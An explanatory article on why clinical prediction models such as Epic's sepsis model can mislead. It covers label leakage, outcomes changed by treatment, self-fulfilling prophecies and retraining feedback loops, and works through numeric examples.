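Hospital records show what happened to patients under the care they received. Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with an infection, and half of them are frail. Without antibiotics, 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the others would become critically ill. Antibiotics halve both risks, and doctors give them mostly to the frail patients.

| | Frail | Not frail | All |
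|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill if no one had antibiotics | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Critically ill among those who had antibiotics | 80 of 400 | 5 of 100 | 85 of 500 |
| Critically ill among those who did not | 40 of 100 | 40 of 400 | 80 of 500 |

The hospital cannot observe the first row. Its records show 165 critically ill patients, or 16.5%, and a model trained on those records will learn that overall rate, along with a risk of 24% instead of 40% for frail patients. These predictions are right for a manager who wants to know how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need if doctors carry on as before, but wrong for a doctor deciding whether to give a frail patient antibiotics. If she treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, she will withhold antibiotics from someone whose risk without them is 40%.

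Training the model only on untreated patients does not solve the problem. Their rate of critical illness is 16%, well below the 25% expected if nobody were treated, because most of them are not frail. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones is also misleading. The rate among treated patients is 17%, which would make antibiotics look slightly harmful.

### Predicting what would happen without treatment

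Counterfactual prediction estimates what would happen under a particular decision, regardless of what the doctor actually decided. Here, a researcher might want to predict Y0, the outcome without antibiotics. One method is to use the untreated patients to represent similar patients who were treated. The 100 untreated frail patients represent all 500 frail patients, so each counts five times. The 400 untreated patients who are not frail represent 500, so each counts 1.25 times. Forty patients in each untreated group became critically ill, so the estimated total without antibiotics is (40 × 5) + (40 × 1.25) = 250, which is correct. The same calculation for treated patients gives 125. Antibiotics lower the risk by 20 percentage points for frail patients and by 5 points for the others, which is what the doctor needs to know.

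The method works only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors judged frailty by eye and never wrote it down, the researcher could not calculate the weights and would be left with 16%. Some patients of every kind must also have gone untreated. If doctors had given antibiotics to all 500 frail patients, the records would not show what happens to frail patients without them. "No antibiotics" must also mean the same thing for every patient, and treating one patient must not affect another, though it may when an infection spreads. Researchers can check the data for groups that doctors always treated, but they cannot tell from the data whether doctors acted on something they did not record.

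Testing such a model is difficult for the same reasons. A model that correctly predicts the untreated risk would predict 250 critically ill patients. The hospital recorded 165, so the model would seem to overestimate the risk by about half, while the ordinary model would seem perfectly calibrated. A fair test has to weight the patients as before, so it depends on the same assumptions. If the records omit frailty, the same error can affect both training and testing, and a wrong model can pass. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets treatment.

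### Labels that depend on a doctor's suspicion

In the infection example, the hospital knew whether each patient became critically ill. With selective labels, how people handle a case determines whether anyone learns the label, as with the loan applicants a bank turns down. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, has a similar problem. Researchers usually identify it from hospital records. Under a common definition called Sepsis-3, a patient must have both failing organs and a suspected infection. Researchers infer suspicion from records showing that a doctor ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and gave antibiotics.

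Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this definition leaves out patients with sepsis who never received that care. A high score for such a patient counts as a false positive, and a low score counts as a true negative. The evaluation therefore penalizes a model for finding patients whom doctors overlook, even though an alert could do the most good for them.

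### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 20 minutes, the model used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. The model's inputs included antibiotics.

In an early independent test on 38,455 hospital stays, Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 and detected only 33% of sepsis cases, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review. The results differed from Epic's own partly because of how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little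 clinical meaning. A later study, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

A more basic question was whether the model detected sepsis before doctors did. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs. The earliest was when doctors first appeared to respond, by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps show how serious an infection is. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, doctors placed such an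 order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The sensitivity and positive predictive value below are for the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors began to respond | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

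Before doctors responded, the model did no better than chance. Only 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert gave doctors no reason to worry more about a flagged patient than about any other.

Kamran and colleagues attribute much of this to label leakage, where a model's inputs contain information that follows from the outcome it is supposed to predict. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests and antibiotics, the orders enter the record and the model's score rises. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, and excluding predictions made after that order lowered the AUC to 0.53. Excluding those made after the order for fluids left it at 0.61.

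Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUC, because early predictions also have less data to draw on. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction therefore seems hard for any model, and Epic's reliance on doctors' orders made it harder.

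Using each stay's highest score may also have exaggerated the contrast. Patients with sepsis typically stayed 268 hours, against 86 hours for the others, so they had more chances to reach a high score before discharge. But they typically met the sepsis criteria after only five hours, which gave them fewer chances before the earlier cut-offs. This might explain why the last AUC is slightly below 0.5. The model still does not look useful, because the same difficulty applied to the simple model, which did slightly better.

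After a 2023 study found that Epic's alerts came late, the company told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had used a higher threshold than most of its customers do, and that a lower one would produce earlier alerts. A lower threshold does make any model's alerts earlier. But AUC takes every threshold into account, so a different threshold could not have improved the model's poor result in Kamran and colleagues' study.

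Still, an alert can change care even when it only repeats what a doctor already suspects. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland in 2019, when only the first version of the model was available. Patients received antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no such improvement. The AUC measured before doctors respond shows whether a model adds information, but a hospital can also benefit from a reminder that gets staff to act faster on information they already have.

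### The right time for an alert

Predicting sepsis before its formal onset is useful only if that onset is close to the time when treatment should start. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked 153 clinicians at three medical centres to read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and say when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that sent its alert exactly at the Sepsis-3 onset would match the label perfectly but prompt treatment an average of seven hours later than these clinicians would have started it.

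The clinicians might not act so early on a real ward. All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey does not show how many patients without it the same clinicians would have treated. Kamran and colleagues, who defined sepsis differently, found in patient records that doctors typically ordered antibiotics only 55 minutes before patients met the criteria. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but in both studies treatment usually started before the labeled onset.

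An earlier alert is not always more useful, though. *Tempo* (2025) describes two sepsis tools that one group of researchers developed in succession. The first detected existing signs of sepsis, and clinicians found it largely redundant because it mostly flagged patients they were already monitoring or treating. The second predicted sepsis before it began, but it led to even fewer changes in care. Patients often looked stable when the alert came, and the hospital had no agreed protocol for responding. The developers suggested aiming alerts at patients whom clinicians tend to overlook and who are likely to benefit from early treatment, which requires estimating the treatment effect as well as the risk.

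The best time to send an alert also depends on how busy the staff are. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which includes a case study of Epic's scores at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, shows that a threshold based on predictions alone is not the best choice when staff can respond to only so many alerts. A nurse can check only one patient at a time, so the value of an alert depends on who else needs attention.

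Researchers have begun to apply the lesson about timing outside medicine. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) evaluates alarms that monitor language models for failures as they generate text. It draws on the Epic results to distinguish alarms that come before a failure starts from those that come around or after the start. An alarm that sounds only after the text has gone wrong may have an excellent AUC but come too late to prevent the failure.

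### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022, and most of the criticism applies to the old one, as Epic pointed out in a statement reported by Vaidya in 2026. The new version combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, while more than 100 still had the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians responded, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the sepsis cases the model caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first responded, depending on the health system. The new model appears to have overcome the main weakness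 of the old one.

Part of that success could come from the alerts themselves. Clinicians saw the second version's alerts during the study, and an alert might have led them to order a culture and antibiotics, which count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the sepsis rate did not change and the hospitals had previously used alerts from the first version.

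A silent test removes this doubt because no one sees the model's scores while it runs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. An AUC of 0.75 is lower than Wong and colleagues' results but far above the first version's 0.47.

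Dutta and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the definition of sepsis used as the label. The same scores had an AUC of 0.94 under the definition the US government uses to judge the quality of hospital care, and 0.85 under the one it uses to track sepsis nationally. The first definition identified 2,366 cases, the second 3,881, and Sepsis-3 5,832. The AUC also depended on which patients were included. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75. A good part of the headline figure therefore came from telling very sick people apart from people well enough to go home, which doctors can often do without a model.

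How predictions are counted can make an even bigger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version silently on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, without training it on local patients. They first gave each stay a single score, as most studies do, using the highest from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. They then checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The average AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the first method.

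The hourly figure better reflects what a doctor experiences, since doctors receive alerts one at a time and do not know which eight hours will matter. It may look especially low because most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival. A model can do well overall by giving higher scores to new arrivals, but this does not help distinguish between two patients who arrived at the same time. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour horizon, using a locally trained model and a different calculation. Neither figure estimates how many patients the model helps.

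### Deaths before and after the alerts

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of 101,138 hospital encounters, tried to measure the effect on patients. One health system turned on alerts from Epic's model on 21 August 2024. The researchers used records from the preceding 14 months to predict statistically what would have happened without the alerts, then compared the predictions with the results up to 26 December. They expected 1.82% of patients to die in hospital, but 1.21% did, which is about 87 fewer deaths than expected among the 14,254 encounters after the alerts began. Long stays and antibiotic use were also lower than expected.

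The study's abstract calls the model the Early Detection of Sepsis Model and gives no version number. Dutta and colleagues use that name for both versions. The second version seems more likely because the health system turned on alerts in 2024, but many hospitals were still using the first. Any comparison with Kamran and colleagues' findings must therefore allow for the possibility that the two studies tested different versions.

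A fall of one-third in all hospital deaths is also surprisingly large for a sepsis alert. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, patients with sepsis accounted for 755 of 1,631 hospital deaths, or 46%. If the share was similar here and the alerts helped only patients with sepsis, they would have had to prevent more than 70% of sepsis deaths to produce that fall. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes non-randomised studies of two other sepsis systems that reported reductions of 17% and 18.7%. The alerts may have contributed to the fall in deaths, but they probably do not explain all of it.

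The study had no concurrent control group of similar patients whose doctors worked without the alerts during the same months. It can show that outcomes improved after the alerts began, and by more than the earlier records predicted. It also makes it less likely that the alerts caused a large rise in deaths, though improvements elsewhere could have hidden some harm. But it cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes at about the same time, such as changes in staffing, other efforts to improve care or the kinds of patients who came in. The season may also have mattered, because the earlier period included a full winter and the later one ended in December. Sepsis was less common in the later period, which could mean that the patients were healthier to begin with.

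This weakness is common in research on sepsis alerts. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care research, reviewed studies published up to August 2023 and found 36 before-and-after studies without a separate comparison group. It summarised them only briefly, separately from the main evidence.

A concurrent control group can change the conclusion. Suppose that similar hospitals without the alerts had also expected 1.82% of their patients to die that autumn, and that 1.30% did. Most of the apparent benefit would then have occurred without the model, leaving a difference of 0.09 percentage points, or about 13 fewer deaths rather than 87.

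## Why can a model look accurate while its use does harm?

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they change some of the outcomes used to calculate its AUC. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that the AUC can rise because the model's use harms patients, or fall because it helps them. A hospital can check the AUC without a control group after doctors start using the model, but a steady or rising AUC doesn't show that the model is helping patients.

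### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Their main example is hypothetical. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the centre to treat fewer people, and it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that uses the growth rate of a tumour to predict the patient's chance of surviving six months. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so patients with them get lower predictions and the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

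Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors if the centre treats everyone | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 500 of 1,000 |
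| Survivors if it treats only slow-growing tumours | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 |

The AUC comes from pairing every survivor with every patient who died. When the centre treats everyone, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. In 90,000 of them (300 × 300), the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, as the model predicted. In 40,000 (200 × 200), the order is reversed. The remaining 120,000 are ties, which each count as half. The AUC is therefore (90,000 + 60,000) / 250,000, or 0.60.

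Under the new policy there are 400 × 600 = 240,000 pairs, of which 120,000 are in the right order, 20,000 are in the wrong order and 100,000 are ties. The AUC is (120,000 + 50,000) / 240,000, or 0.71. Survival has fallen from 50% to 40%, yet the model now seems better at predicting who will survive, because all 100 extra deaths are among patients it had already ranked lower.

The centre could have withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours instead. That would have spared 500 people the side effects without causing any deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60. Anyone who compared the two policies by AUC would choose the one that causes 100 deaths.

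### An effective treatment that lowers the AUC

The opposite can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. In the earlier infection example, 40% of frail patients and 10% of the others would become critically ill without antibiotics, and antibiotics halve the risk. Suppose this time that nobody received antibiotics until the hospital introduced a model, and doctors now give them to every frail patient.

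| | Frail | Not frail | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill before the model | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 250 of 1,000 |
| Critically ill after the model | 100 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 150 of 1,000 |

When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 200 of the 250 critically ill patients were frail (a sensitivity of 80%), and 450 of the other 750 were not (a specificity of 60%), so the AUC was 0.70. After the change, the sensitivity is 100 out of 150, or 67%, and the specificity is 450 out of 850, or 53%. The AUC has fallen to 0.60, while the rate of critical illness has fallen from 25% to 15%.

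A better drug would make the model look even worse. If it cut the risk for frail patients to 5%, only 7.5% of all patients would become critically ill, but the AUC would be 0.41, worse than guessing. In a 2019 article, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out that a model seems to deteriorate faster when the treatment it prompts works better, because successful treatment weakens the link between the predictors and the outcome. The usual remedy is to refit the model to recent data, but they warn that this may not be the best response and recommend modelling the outcome and the treatment together.

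The apparent decline can also lead doctors to stop using a model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the drop never comes, the prediction looks like a false alarm, and doctors may stop trusting the model. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, a falling score could be a sign of success, but they could also be following a model that no longer works. The record can therefore only rule out success as the explanation, and only if hardly anyone acted on the predictions.

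Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the possibility that successful prevention may also have lowered the AUC in the early independent test of Epic's sepsis model, which was only 0.63. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because prevention would also have lowered the AUC of 0.87 that Kamran and colleagues calculated from every prediction up to discharge.

### What determines the direction

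Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is the same or higher after deployment. They call it harmful to a group of patients if that group does worse under the new policy than under the old one. By these definitions, a self-fulfilling model can be harmful, beneficial or neither. They call a model "beneficial self-defeating" if its use helps patients but lowers its AUC.

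Their proof covers a deliberately simple situation. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast, so it divides patients into two groups. The treatment and the outcome are also yes-or-no. The earlier policy was to treat either everyone or no one, and the new policy is to treat only one group. The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the model changes the treatment of exactly one group. The other group's results stay as they were, so the AUC can change only because the first group moves closer to the second or further away. For two groups of equal size:

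AUC = 0.5 + gap / (8 × overall rate × (1 − overall rate))

The gap is the outcome rate in the higher-scoring group minus the rate in the lower-scoring group. In the radiotherapy example, it widened from 20 to 40 percentage points, and the AUC rose from 0.5 + 0.2 / (8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60 to 0.5 + 0.4 / (8 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.71. In the antibiotics example, it narrowed from 30 points to 10. The overall outcome rate also changes, but the proof shows that the AUC always moves in the same direction as the gap.

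The gap between the groups can widen because the group with the worse outlook got worse, which is a harm, or because the group with the better outlook got better, which is a benefit. The earlier policy and the type of outcome together show which group's treatment changed, giving eight cases.

| Predicted outcome | Who gets treatment now | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
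| Good, such as survival | Patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as critical illness | Patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as critical illness | Patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the antibiotics example in the last. A well-known pneumonia model shows how the case in the third row can arise. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers hoped to identify patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model gave a low risk to patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had been giving them effective intensive care. If doctors had sent these patients home,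 more of them would probably have died, and their death rate would have moved closer to that of the high-risk patients. The AUC would have fallen, just as it did when antibiotics helped frail patients.

The table does not include the model's AUC before deployment. A model with an excellent AUC, confirmed at several other hospitals, can be as harmful as one with a poor AUC.

The table is also less informative than it looks when a treatment helps every patient. Giving such a treatment only to high-risk patients always lowers the AUC, and giving it only to low-risk patients always raises it. In both cases, patients benefit if doctors previously treated no one and are harmed if doctors previously treated everyone. The direction of the change in AUC adds information only when nobody knows whether the treatment helps the group whose care has changed.

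To see how much a harmful policy could raise the AUC, van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many versions of their two-group situation. They varied how well the treatment worked and how much its effect differed between the groups, focusing on treatments that were beneficial on average. Some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, about as much as in the radiotherapy example. Such increases did not require an extreme treatment effect or a large difference in effect between the groups.

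### Calibration before and after

A second theorem shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then its use either left each group's treatment unchanged or changed it in a way that made no difference to the predicted outcome. Before deployment, the predicted risk for each group matches the group's actual outcome rate under the earlier treatment policy. If the prediction still matches afterwards, the rate must be the same as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

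That conclusion is a little too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. Suppose the cancer centre had used a model that predicts death, and had given radiotherapy only to the higher-risk patients, those with fast-growing tumours. The predicted risks of 60% and 40% would be correct before and after this change. Yet using the model would have spared 500 people the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

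The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues also relies on each group having its own predicted risk. A model with more predictors often gives the same risk to patients who respond differently to treatment. Imagine 500 patients with a predicted risk of 40%. A drug lowers the risk to 20% for half of them and raises it to 60% for the rest. If doctors give all 500 the drug, 40% will still have the event, and the model will look perfectly calibrated even though the drug changed every patient's risk.

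Where the theorem holds, good calibration after deployment should not reassure a hospital, and poor calibration may mean the model is working. Van Geloven and colleagues call predictions like those from the hospital's infection records risks "under current care", because they hold only while that care continues. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins, has the same limitation, because its developers ignored statins that patients began taking during the study.

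Calibration does reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. In the antibiotics example, the model predicts that 40% of frail patients will become critically ill, but only 20% do. Both models are wrong by 20 percentage points, yet more patients died than under the old policy in the first example, and fewer became critically ill in the second. If a model was well calibrated at the start, its predictions record how each group fared under the old policy. Comparing them with the new results is therefore a before-and-after comparison, with the same weaknesses as the study of deaths after sepsis alerts. A hospital that treats the difference only as poor calibration and corrects the predictions will erase that record.

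### More than two groups

Real models usually divide patients into many risk levels, and the table can then be wrong. Suppose a centre treats 500 patients with another cancer. With treatment, survival is 60% among the 100 patients with the best outlook, 50% among the 100 with a middling outlook and 40% among the 300 with the worst. The centre stops treating the last two groups. Only the middle group was benefiting from treatment, and its survival falls to 20%. Overall survival drops from 46% to 40%, and the AUC drops from 0.58 to 0.53 because the model now ranks the middle group above patients who do better. The first row of the table wrongly treats a falling AUC in this situation as a sign of benefit.

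The assumption about the earlier policy also matters because doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. In the original infection example, they gave antibiotics to 400 of the 500 frail patients and 100 of the others. Suppose a model leads them to treat all the frail patients and nobody else. The number of critically ill patients falls from 120 to 100 in the frail group but rises from 45 to 50 in the other. In the simple case that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, a policy that harms one group also does harm on average, because the other group's results do not change. In this example, the average improves while the less frail group does worse, which neither the AUC nor the overall rate of critical illness would show.

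Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They recommend the table only for judging whether a model has done harm after a hospital deployed it without proper evaluation. The more general lesson does not depend on the simplifying assumptions, since one example of a harmful model with a rising AUC shows that a rising AUC does not prove safety.

Nobody knows how often this happens in practice. The mechanism is most plausible when a treatment is scarce or burdensome and doctors reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. Doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a hospital that refuses ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient who has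 had a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, so the hospital refuses ECMO and the patient dies, as predicted. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it never offers them the treatment.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, gives a more everyday example. A hospital wants a model to identify people who need intensive rehabilitation after a knee replacement. Money is short, so the hospital offers the rehabilitation mainly to those with the best predicted recovery. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions. The hospital could have used the same model to direct rehabilitation to those who needed it, so the harm comes only from its choice of whom to help.

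In the same collection, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at Edinburgh, says the National Health Service did not yet use such models widely in April 2025. He considers the problem less serious for diagnostic tools, such as those that help doctors read scans.

### Monitoring patients as well as predictions

Regulators in the United States and Europe encourage developers to monitor AI systems after deployment, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the guidance focused on predictive performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study in which only 9% of the AI health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

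A hospital could instead monitor patient outcomes separately for each important group. In the radiotherapy example, this would reveal the problem, because survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls from 40% to 20% for fast-growing ones. But this is another before-and-after comparison, so other changes can hide some of the harm. If a new drug raised survival with fast-growing tumours by 15 percentage points in the same month, the hospital would see survival fall only from 40% to 35%.

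Changes are also hard to detect in small groups. With 30 patients before the change and 30 after, the 95% confidence interval for a fall from 40% to 20% runs from a fall of 43 percentage points to a rise of 3. The hospital also has to know which groups to examine, and the people a policy harms may share a characteristic that the model does not use and that nobody thought to check. Monitoring by subgroup is still much better than watching the AUC because it measures what the hospital cares about, but it cannot by itself show that the model caused a change.

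Another approach is to monitor the model only in untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment has not altered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that the AUC is still misleading, because the untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risks. Suppose doctors give antibiotics to 450 of the 500 frail patients and to none of the 500 others. Among the untreated patients, 20 of the 50 frail ones and 50 of the 500 others become critically ill. The AUC among them is 0.61 instead of 0.70, although the predicted risks of 40% and 10% are still exactly right.

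Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration at each level of predicted risk. This works if, among patients with the same prediction, doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to how ill the patients would become without treatment. It can also work if doctors tend to treat the sicker patients, as long as that tendency stays constant, because the resulting bias cancels out when the hospital looks for changes over time. But doctors may come to trust a model more or less as they gain experience with it, which could change the bias. The method detected a loss of calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic in a model that predicts nausea after surgery. A hospital can use the method to find out whether a model still predicts the untreated risk correctly, but not whether patients are better off because doctors use the model.

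To learn that, a hospital needs a concurrent control group. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change outcomes, describes hold-out sets, which are groups of patients who do not receive the treatment a model recommends, so that researchers can see what happens without it. Withholding treatment can harm patients. In the antibiotics example, it would cause 20 more critical illnesses for every 100 frail patients in the hold-out set. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns which caregivers have access to the model, so nobody has to withhold a treatment that the model has already recommended for a patient.

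## What happens when a system's actions change the cases it meets next?

When a model's predictions stop matching outcomes, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent records. But if people acted on the old predictions, the new model learns from records that include the effects of those actions. Repeated retraining can make a hospital alternate between good and bad decisions. It can also settle on a model whose predictions are correct but whose use leaves patients worse off than they need to be.

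### A retraining loop

Suppose that each year a hospital sees patients from a group with a 40% risk of a serious complication if untreated. A treatment halves the risk, and doctors give it to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 25%. The first model is trained on records of untreated patients and correctly predicts 40%, so doctors treat the whole group and only 20% have the complication. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, and the new model predicts 20%. Doctors stop treating the group, and the risk returns to 40%.

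| Year | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

Each model fits its training data perfectly, but its predictions are wrong by 20 percentage points when doctors use it. Over ten years, the group has 3,000 complications, compared with the 2,000 it would have had if the hospital had never retrained the first model.

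*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination. A high risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, which makes flu rarer. Someone who looks only at the new figures may then conclude that vaccination is unnecessary.

The swings can be smaller if doctors do not follow a strict threshold. Suppose the share of the group they treat is twice the predicted risk. If the model predicts 40%, they treat 80% of the group, and the risk falls to 24%. After retraining, the model predicts 24%, so doctors treat 48% and the risk rises to 30.4%. Over the next two rounds, the risk is 27.8% and then 28.9%, and the predictions eventually settle at 28.6%.

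Liley and colleagues proved that when higher scores lead to more intervention, predictions can either settle or keep swinging, depending on how strongly the actual risk responds to the predicted risk. If each extra percentage point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by 0.4 points, the swings shrink. If it lowers the actual risk by a full point or more, the predictions do not settle.

### Simulated losses in intensive care

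In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in the first five days. The researchers varied how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked.

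| Simulated scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| The hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new mortality model | 8% to 15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| The hospital uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The researchers measured specificity with sensitivity held at 90%, so the loss means more false alarms for the same share of deaths detected. The results for two models suggest that a hospital can't solve the problem by maintaining each model separately. Doctors who prevent kidney injuries probably also prevent some deaths, which changes the records used to train a mortality model.

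These losses were simulated and may not have occurred in any hospital. Some of the lost specificity could even reflect successful treatment, since a warning is counted as a false alarm when treatment prevents the death. But a model that learns from such cases may assign a low risk to people who are safe only because doctors treat them. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and they recommend that developers simulate their updating plans for each hospital.

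### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a customer with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes the customer more likely to default. Predictions can also change the facts that a model uses as inputs. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues imagine families buying books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school.

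Perdomo and colleagues describe this influence with a distribution map, D(θ). For every model θ that someone could deploy, the map gives the cases and outcomes that would follow. Ordinary machine learning assumes that these are the same for every model. With feedback, each round of retraining uses data that the previous model helped to produce:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

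A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it produces itself.

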